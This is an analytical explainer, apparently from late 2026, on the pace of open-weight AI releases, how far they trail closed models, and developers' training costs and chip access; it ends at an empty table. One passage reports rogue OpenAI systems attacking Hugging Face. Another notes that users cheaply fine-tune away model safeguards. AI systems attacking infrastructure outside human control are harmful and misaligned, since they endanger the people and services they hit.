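# Can the pace of open-weight AI releases last if frontier models may not be published?

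## What is an open-weight release, and how is its pace measured?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. A closed model is available only through its developer's website or programming interface, or is not released at all.

Publishing a model's parameters, or weights, used to be normal. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by a software analyst firm, traces the practice back to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and dates the turn away from it to GPT-2. OpenAI withheld that model in 2019, citing spam and offensive output, and published the weights nine months later. As models became more valuable, more companies kept them closed, and the best American models are now all closed. Open releases regained momentum in December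 2024, when DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, published the weights of a strong model. About a month later, the chipmaker Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. With rare exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 have come from China.

In the parts of 2026 for which a list exists, developers published a notable open-weight model roughly every two days. They can sustain that pace only while they are willing and allowed to release the weights of their best models, and both conditions look less secure than they did. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on when it will withhold weights.

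### What a downloader gets

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs are good, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored as a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for a home computer. Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters and takes up 55.6 gigabytes. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a copy compressed to 16.8 gigabytes on his own computer.

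Someone who uses a hosted model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. The company sets the price, decides which requests the model should refuse, and can change or retire the model at any time. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without sending data elsewhere. They can also train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, or sell access to it. On the day Moonshot published the K3 weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and most of them charged the same price as Moonshot. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the appeal of open models to control, privacy, the ability to audit and modify them, and cost.

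Control can be important in an emergency. In 2026, rogue OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights. Its staff tried to get help from leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to RedMonk, the company instead defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The same freedom means that nobody can take a release back. A company that finds a fault in a hosted model can fix it or switch the model off. Once weights are published, people copy and share them indefinitely; open-weight models "come with no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts it. Users can train away built-in safeguards at little cost, or weaken them by accident during fine-tuning, in ways that standard tests often miss. Licence terms don't reliably prevent misuse either.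 Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but someone allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. A rule against publishing dangerous weights therefore has to take effect before publication, because it is hard to enforce afterwards.

An open-weight release gives users less than an open-source one. Open-source software has public code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. With a model's weights, people can run and alter the model, but rebuilding it would also take the training code and data, which developers rarely publish. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers 95 notable models from 2025, both open and closed. Eighty were released without training code, and only four with open-source training code. OECD's *AI openness* notes that "open source", a term rooted in software,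 does not capture what developers can share or hold back in AI.

Licences vary too. Cohere, a Canadian company, allows only non-commercial use of its small Tiny Aya model. A business that sells hosted access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never open source, which Willison approves of. RedMonk says courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, licences that rest on copyright have no legal basis. All of these models are still open-weight, because anyone can download and run them.

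The main Chinese developers in 2026 are Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax, StepFun and Tencent (Hy). Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models until the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. China also has many smaller developers, and Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* covered 19 Chinese laboratories in summer 2025. American developers include Nvidia (Nemotron), Google (Gemma), IBM (Granite), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Microsoft, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and startups such as Thinking Machines (Inkling) and Arcee AI (Trinity). Europe has one developer of comparable standing, the French company Mistral. American open-weight models tend to be small enough for local hardware, though Inkling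 has 952 billion parameters. Chinese models usually have 70 billion or more.

### Four things that people call pace

Strictly, pace is the number of notable open-weight releases in a given period. People also use the word for how capable the best open-weight model is. Sometimes they mean the lag between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it, or the release delay between a developer announcing a model and publishing its weights.

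These measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, the best closed model gains two points a month on a test and scores 68 in December of year one. In year two, the open-weight developers stop publishing their largest models and publish many small ones instead. The best open-weight model of each year comes out in December.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight releases | 10 | 20 |
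| Best score among them | 60 | 58 |
| Lag | 4 months | 17 months |
| Release delay | 2 weeks | 100 days |

Closed models had reached 60 points in August of year one, four months before the first open-weight model did. They had reached 58, the score of the best open-weight release of year two, in July of year one, 17 months before that release. Open-weight releases had doubled in number, but everyone who depends on them for difficult work would be worse off.

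One recent figure for the real lag is an average of four months since January 2026, from *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI.

### Counting the releases

The measured pace of open-weight releases varies by a factor of thousands depending on what counts as a release. The largest counts come from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload models, including adapted copies of other people's. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises an analysis covering January to August 2026, in which the site's public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million. But 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, so nearly all of that growth is in models that hardly anyone uses.

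The gap can be wide for a single company. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Baidu went from no releases on its site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while Stanford HAI lists one notable Baidu model for 2025.

That list is the closest thing to a count with stated criteria. Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. The list has 119 models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, counting both open and closed models. In 2025 the most common form of release was access through a programming interface, with 45 models, followed by open weights without restrictions. The decline may be overstated, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database and the 2025 figure comes from a February 2026 snapshot. The criteria also make it hard for a good model to qualify if many other good ones have already come out that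 year, even if it is widely used.

A brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, shows a very different trend. *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports 22 active language models from 9 developers on the market in January 2024, and 453 from 47 developers in April 2026. These figures count the models available at a given moment, and they too include both open and closed models.

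RedMonk's figure is also a stock, covering 96 models, of which about 49 (51%) are open in some fashion. Older counts found a similar share. In June 2024, *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) counted 84 large-scale models with downloadable weights among those whose training compute was known. Most were trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), well below the largest closed models. For 2025, *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* cites an OECD finding that more than half of commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) were open-weight. If the open share has stayed near half while the total on offer has risen about twentyfold, the number of open-weight models has also risen steeply. That inference is rough, since no two of these counts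 cover the same set of models.

The figure of 857 models, which circulated widely in October 2026, comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which was checking how often Chinese companies publish safety tests. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm covered nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) divides the models into 741 product models and 116 research models, each logged with its date, its licence and whether its weights were available. The 857 therefore include models whose weights nobody can download, as well as separate sizes and versions of one model, which each company names in its own way. They average about 150 a year, though the rate was surely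 lower at the start and higher at the end.

The most useful evidence on the rate in 2026 is two short lists. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, covers the ten main open-weight releases between 27 January and 17 February. Eight came from Chinese developers, and the models ranged from 3 billion to a trillion parameters. lvwerra (2026), in *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report*, which draws on the site's own data, lists 15 releases in the 29 days from 16 June to 14 July. Both work out at about one release every two days. The agreement is encouraging, but each compiler decided which releases to include, and the two lists together cover less than two months.

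A quarterly count of open-weight releases above a stated threshold of size or capability would show whether the pace is rising or falling, but nobody seems to publish one.

### How long the weights take to arrive

Many developers now sell access to a model first and publish the weights later. According to RedMonk, the wait is usually 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones, when their weights are published at all. RedMonk also finds that the delays are getting longer overall, and thinks developers now delay more often for commercial reasons than for safety reviews.

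Meta is the clearest case of a delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights. It published some early Llama models on the day it announced them, but Llama 3.1 took 96 days, and it never published the weights of a later model, Behemoth. In August 2026 Meta promised weights "soon" for a small model, Muse Glimmer, then announced a newer version, also promising weights later, before it had published the first version's weights.

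Individual Chinese releases mostly fit the pattern. Z.ai gave subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. The exception is GLM-5.4, which Z.ai launched in November without weights. Willison notes that Z.ai is withholding them until it has finished strengthening the model's safeguards.

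The average delay leaves out models whose weights are never released, so a developer that withholds its slowest releases altogether will look faster. Dating an open-weight model from its announcement also makes the lag look shorter than it is for people who need the weights. Adding twelve days to a four-month lag makes little difference, but adding a hundred days would nearly double it.

### Ceilings, fixed and moving

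A ceiling is a law or company policy that bars developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. It doesn't limit how many models they can publish below that level.

A fixed ceiling is set at an absolute level, such as an amount of training compute or the ability to do something dangerous. A moving ceiling is set a certain distance below the best existing models and rises as they improve. In the invented example, closed models pass 70 points in January of year two. With a fixed ceiling at 70, the gap between the best closed model and the best model that anyone may publish then widens by two points a month while the rule is in force. With a moving ceiling ten points below the best closed model, the gap stays at ten points, or five months.

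Legal thresholds written in FLOP behave like fixed thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that the first notable model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025, and extrapolates to about 30 such models within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by modelling how training compute varies across each year's releases, then counting the models above each threshold. Epoch AI warns that projections of this kind are too low once a threshold falls behind the frontier (the highest capability of any publicly available model), because models that would once have been notable no longer qualify.

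A moving ceiling avoids that drift, but someone has to keep measuring the best model and decide which models count. The ceiling will be lower if it includes only publicly available models than if it also includes the stronger ones that companies keep for their own use.

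## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

Estimates made in 2026 of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models range from about two months to ten. Some of that variation is real, because open-weight models come closer to the frontier in some kinds of work than in others. Much of the rest comes from how people measure the lag, especially which tests they use.

### Counting the days

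The newest estimate comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which measures the lag in days using scores from Artificial Analysis. That company gives every model the same tests and publishes its rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The lag on a given day is the number of days since a closed model first scored at least as well as the best open-weight model available that day.

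For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of late 2026, that first date works out at about 1 September. Moonshot published the weights on or about 4 November, so the model was roughly 64 days behind at release. Raschka's figure had risen to 93 days by 3 December, because another 29 days had passed without anyone publishing a better open-weight model.

The smaller number measures how fast Moonshot caught up, and the larger one measures how old the capabilities of the best downloadable model were on 3 December. Raschka's figure for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days, which is the relevant figure for downstream users who can't or won't use a Chinese model.

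The lag grows between record-setting releases, so its average depends on how often developers set new records as well as on how quickly they catch up. If each record-setting model is *a* days behind when its weights come out, and the next one follows *g* days later, the lag grows from *a* to *a* + *g* and averages *a* + *g*/2. For models that are 64 days behind at release, the average lag is 94 days if a new record comes every 60 days and 154 days if one comes every 180 days.

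Most open-weight releases don't affect how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open-weight models up to June 2026 and found that only 23 had beaten every open-weight model before them. The lag would have been the same if developers had not released the other 301.

The 93-day lag covers only levels that open-weight models have already reached, so it doesn't mean that an open-weight model will match the best closed model within 93 days. By early December, none had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the lag behind that model was still growing.

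People also disagree about what counts as catching up. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind by yaroslavvb's estimate, which matches it to Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* counts it as level with GPT-4o, then seven months old, although it scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. SemiAnalysis also uses different tests for each period, arguing that each benchmark suits only its own period and a fixed set misleads. Both ways of matching models are defensible, and the resulting estimates differ by nearly three months.

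### The estimates and what they rest on

Epoch AI measured the gap the same way in October 2025 and May 2026, using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports the second measurement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used published data from METR, a research group that scores models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Tom's Hardware describes Mozilla's result in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

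| Who | Published | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR's task lengths | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
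| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | 93 days on 3 December |

Going by Epoch AI's two averages, the lag seems to be growing slightly. The gap went from about 7 points to 8, which Edwards and Emberson compare to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so closed models took eight and a half months to gain those 8 points, about twice the lag in Edwards and Emberson's headline.

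The scores Epoch AI published with the result also give longer lags. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. Epoch AI's average presumably treats models with close scores as level, which the uncertainty would justify. K2.6's plausible range is 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had passed it more than eight months earlier. At the top, it would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, which was on sale at the time. The models probably share some of this error, so the lag is less uncertain than that range implies, but an estimate of four months could easily be off by two.

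AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

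AISI's range of four to seven months was down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar figure from Lyptus Research, 5.7 months across 291 tasks. Yet in October Epoch AI found GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind. The tests differ, so the lag may not really have grown, but there is a plausible reason it could have. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned in July that its result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat them. Such a jump lengthens the lag only later, if open-weight developers take longer than usual to match it.

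Estimates for a single model vary as much as the averages do. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the lag had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thought the lag was at least four months and most likely six, because the model seemed to do better on benchmarks than in practice. thezvi added that "the months are denser now". If closed models are improving faster than they used to, the same four-month lag means a larger difference in capability.

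Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using a single number for the gap because it hides which capabilities the open-weight models have caught up on. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found support for this by repeating one calculation on 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately.

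Most of these numbers are also for models that somebody else runs. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla compared hosted services. It adds that on Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. That estimate is a better guide than the four-month one for someone who wants to run a model at home.

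### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, including the people who train models, whereas testers keep the questions in a private benchmark secret. Whether a benchmark is public or private affects the measured lag more than anything else discussed here.

The clearest evidence is a 2026 comparison covering 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such crossings, the lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. On both kinds, it was shortest around the release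 of R1 and has grown since.

The usual explanation is that open-weight developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests, so their models can score well on those questions without being equally good at new ones. Closed developers can do the same, but they have more paying customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores for attention. If that is right, the lag on ordinary work could be longer than even the private tests show, because testers and developers tend to pick similar tasks.

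Artificial Analysis (2026) has been moving its index in the same direction, and in September it announced version 4.2 with more private test sets "to prevent gaming". One addition, AA-Briefcase, tests models on business projects that last several simulated weeks, with thousands of files to read and no internet connection. On the next revision, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it came out in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison noted that no model with open weights, or with weights about to be released, had ever scored so close to the top.

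Then Artificial Analysis released the fifth version, and the gap grew from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro now at 46. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a gap of 18 points a few weeks later. By then Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead, so the increase from 12 to 18 came from a better closed model.

A point does not measure the same amount on both versions of the index, and Raschka warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The increase in the gap from 3 to 12 points therefore doesn't show how much public tests had overstated Kimi's performance. A 12-point gap on the harder version also need not mean four times as many months as a 3-point gap on the easier one.

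Private questions can't be the whole explanation either, since version 4.2 had already added AA-Briefcase and given more weight to questions kept from developers. In the fifth version, AA-Briefcase counts for 15%, and AutomationBench-AA, which uses 657 unpublished office tasks, counts for another 5%. Much of the rest of that version is new. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did worse on a newly added test of how often models make things up. For a few months, a new test works much like a private one, because developers haven't had time to prepare for it. Some of the 12 points may therefore disappear as developers train on similar tasks, whether or not their models improve at anything else.

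One good reply to the private-test evidence is that the companies hosting the models may make them perform worse. A tester who sends private questions to a Chinese developer's own service risks giving them away, so many use other companies that host the same weights. Those hosts sometimes compress the weights to save money, set different defaults or introduce software errors. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began measuring how much this lowers accuracy, starting with GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It runs a fixed set of tests on each host's copy and expresses the result as a percentage of what its own copy of the official weights achieves, as its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* explains.

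Closed models gained about one ECI point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a host that lowers a model's score by two points adds roughly two months to its measured lag. AISI didn't use the developers' own services either. Separately, it thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Other faults in the comparison favour the closed models more directly. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the comparison counts as private, and closed developers' systems receive the ARC-AGI puzzles whenever someone tests their models on them. Either could have raised closed models' scores early and so made the open-weight lag look longer than it is. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed side more chances to get a high score by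 luck. The private tests also lean towards hard reasoning, so some of the apparent effect of keeping questions secret may come from the subject matter instead.

None of this seems big enough to remove the difference between the private and public test results. Taking a month or two off the private-test lag for bad hosting and leaked questions still leaves six to nine months, compared with four to six on public tests. The longer estimate is probably the better guide for work unlike anything in a benchmark, but it is probably too pessimistic for routine coding, where the lag has nearly disappeared in Dborin's numbers.

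### The forecast for 3 December 2026

Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, published the forecast on 22 June 2026. The lag on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since around the summer of 2024. Dborin extended a line of best fit through the lag and found that it reached zero on about 3 December, when an open-weight model would be as good as any closed one.

On the day itself, Raschka's figure for the gap was 93 days. In June the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind by yaroslavvb's count, or a little over 100 days. A forecast of no change would therefore have missed by about ten days, which is better than the line did. The comparison is imperfect because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. But on the older tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still three points short of the best closed model in October, so the line would have missed on those too.

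Dborin rightly did not believe it. The same post includes an analysis of 18 measures, whose average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months throughout the period, and Dborin concluded that the answer depended on what one measured. The flat line was also too high, by nearly two months, though it came closer than the falling one. The breakdown suggests that the falling line was a poor forecast because much of the improvement had come from coding, where the lag had already dropped from 15 months to one or two and had little room to fall further.

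Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, and open-weight models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 of a doubling, each month. At those rates, they would catch up in just under eleven months, around July 2027. A November article in Tom's Hardware instead projects a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models if tighter rules on chips and on copying from closed models take hold.

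## Can open-weight developers keep paying for training?

Open-weight models can keep catching up only if their developers continue to pay for training, which tends to cost more with each generation of models. Alibaba, Tencent, Google and Nvidia can fund it from their other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models, have much less other income to draw on.

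So far investors have paid. Those four companies raised about $30 billion between July and October 2026. Their customers contribute little. At the two companies that publish accounts, gross profit covered 12% and 7% of research and development (R&D) spending in the first half of the year.

### What a release costs

The best-known training cost for an open-weight model is the $5.58 million for DeepSeek's V3. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training the model had taken 2.79 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days of continuous running. The cost assumes a price of $2 per GPU hour. According to the technology website Live in the Future, the figure encouraged people who thought Western companies were overspending.

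DeepSeek's cost figure covered only the final training run. It left out staff and, as the company said at the time, earlier research and trial runs.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much the rest of the computing adds. They compared what three companies spent on the final runs of their released models with everything those companies spent on R&D compute. Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so for most models they converted training compute into dollars:

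cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H800 chip peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, achieves 15% to 35% of that peak, and that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

| | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
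|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. If DeepSeek spent in similar proportions, a $5.58 million run would put its R&D compute spending between $25 million and $58 million. The MiniMax share is the least certain of the three, because about 40% of its final-run total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

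Post-training, the stage after pre-training, is a growing part of the cost of training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The model spends most of that time generating text, which uses chips less fully than pre-training does. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, each FLOP therefore costs at least twice as much as in pre-training.

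The accounts of the two listed companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, show the other costs. Both joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and each has since published an *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The Z.ai figures below use the exchange rate in its announcement.

| January to June 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
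| Cost of sales | $104 million | $96 million |
| R&D | $317 million | $297 million |
| Pay for all staff (spread across the cost lines) | $72 million | $69 million |
| Employees | 981 | 568 |
| Adjusted loss | $292 million | $293 million |

R&D makes up about two thirds of each company's spending. Staff account for around 15%, a small share for a technology company, because computing dominates spending.

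Cost of sales, mainly the computing used to answer customers' requests, makes up a little over a fifth of spending. Revenue covers this cost, so serving users does not cause the losses. A year earlier Z.ai was selling access to its models at a slight loss. It now keeps 24.6% of that revenue as gross profit, after roughly doubling its average price and cutting the cost of each token (a word fragment that models read or write) by 80%. Rival hosts can still take some of the revenue by offering the same weights.

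Both companies would need a long time to close the gap through sales. Their gross profits are growing faster than their R&D spending and would cover it in about three years if last year's growth rates held. But MiniMax's gross profit would then have to be about 200 times larger than it is today, so it is reasonable to expect several more years of losses.

### How much computing the models take

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and calls it the largest known training run. Its table lists about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, almost 150 times less.

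Published estimates for 2026 open-weight models are scarce, but a standard rule of six FLOP per active parameter per training token gives a rough figure for pre-training compute. Most large open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters, the active ones, on each token. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

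InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025) reports that Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, has 18 billion active parameters and a training corpus of about 30 trillion tokens.

Estimating Kimi K3's pre-training compute takes more guesswork. Moonshot's model card for K3 lists 104 billion active parameters. Pre-training took about 1 × 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used only as much text as for K2, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if it kept K2's ratio of text to active parameters.

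| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Rough cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | $8 million |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | $7 million |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.2 × 10^24 | $7 million |
| Kimi K3 | 1 to 3 × 10^25 | $22 million to $71 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | $1.1 billion |

The cost estimates use Denain and Wu's formula for every model, assuming that chips run at 25% of peak and rent for $2 an hour. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is about a third higher than its published cost. The estimates for the newer Chinese models are probably too low, because the six-FLOP rule leaves out post-training.

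Even so, K3, the largest open-weight model of July 2026, probably used 16 to 50 times less training compute than Grok 4, a closed model that was by then a year old. Better engineering explains some of that difference. Moonshot says that changes to K3's design and training make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. By that figure, reaching K3's capability at K2's efficiency would take up to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still well below the compute used for Grok 4.

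By the estimates in the cost column, the final run is also very cheap compared with the sums these companies raise. Pre-training K3 would have cost about $180 million even at the top of Denain and Wu's price range and the bottom of their utilisation range. Most of the money goes on the work surrounding the run.

### Larger runs, and fewer of them

Suppose the compute a developer can devote to final runs grows by a factor of *b* each year, while the compute used in each run grows by a factor of *c*. The number of final runs it can do is then multiplied by *b*/*c* every year.

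Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to its *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a developer's computing power grows at the second rate and the compute each run needs grows at the first, the developer can do half as many runs each year. If it starts with eight large runs a year, it can do four the next year, then two, then one.

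Budgets at the listed companies have grown more slowly than training runs. MiniMax's R&D spending rose 2.4-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Z.ai's rose only 1.3-fold. If chip prices stayed the same and both companies tried to match fivefold annual growth in run size, each year MiniMax could fund about half as many large runs as the year before, and Z.ai just over a quarter as many.

A rough calculation shows how tight Z.ai's training budget already is. If two thirds of its R&D spending in the first half of 2026 went on compute, and 12.3% of that compute spending went on final training runs as before, it had about $26 million for final runs. That would pay for one run the size of K3's at the lowest cost estimate, but none at the highest. It would pay for three or four runs the size of GLM-5.3-Flash's.

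Z.ai has responded by training its existing models for longer. It released six versions of GLM in about eleven months, from 4.6 to 5.3. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2. The only difference is an extra month of post-training, which Z.ai says raised the share of tasks completed on its own coding test by more than 50%. Z.ai also economized with a new design, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has few active parameters and which the company says beats GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price.

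This means a shortage of money need not reduce the pace of releases. A developer that can afford only one large run a year can still publish five or six models from it, though capability would improve more slowly. Z.ai does not expect post-training to substitute for large runs indefinitely. It says the base model sets the upper limit on intelligence, and it is already training a larger one.

### Getting the chips

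Money helps only if a developer can buy chips with it. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules. It had the same peak speed as Nvidia's flagship H100 but slower connections between chips. A year after the first rules, the US government barred sales of the H800 to China too.

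Those early rules covered chip sales but not remote use, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in a data centre abroad. Renting is normal in any case. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax gets all its R&D compute from cloud services and that Z.ai gets most of its compute from outside suppliers. Z.ai lists this dependence among its main business risks. Its prepayments, mostly for computing, rose from about $17 million to $185 million in the first half of 2026. Companies usually pay that far ahead when supply is short.

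How Moonshot got the chips for K3 is in dispute. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that a White House official accused the company of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist. If the accusation is true, K3 is poor evidence of what Chinese developers can train on chips they can buy legally, and stricter enforcement would hurt them more than their results so far suggest.

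Chinese chips are the alternative, and they have progressed further in serving users than in training models. Z.ai runs models on a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips. It says the cost per token for coding work is now comparable with mainstream imported chips, although limited memory capacity and bandwidth made this difficult. TechInsights' *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes V4 as running on Huawei chips, but that does not establish that DeepSeek trained it on them. Serving on domestic chips still helps training because it frees imported chips. Moonshot says demand for K3 has strained its computing capacity.

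Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. A training run that used all of Colossus 2 for a month would take Horinger about fourteen months. But K3 probably needed less than 7% of Grok 4's compute, so Horinger could in principle pre-train a K3-sized model in the time Colossus 2 would need for another Grok 4. This generously assumes that Huawei's chips work as well for training as their raw capacity implies, and it would stop being true after another year or two of fivefold growth in training compute.

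### Who is paying

Chinese developers raised most of their money in a few months.

| Developer | When (2026) | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
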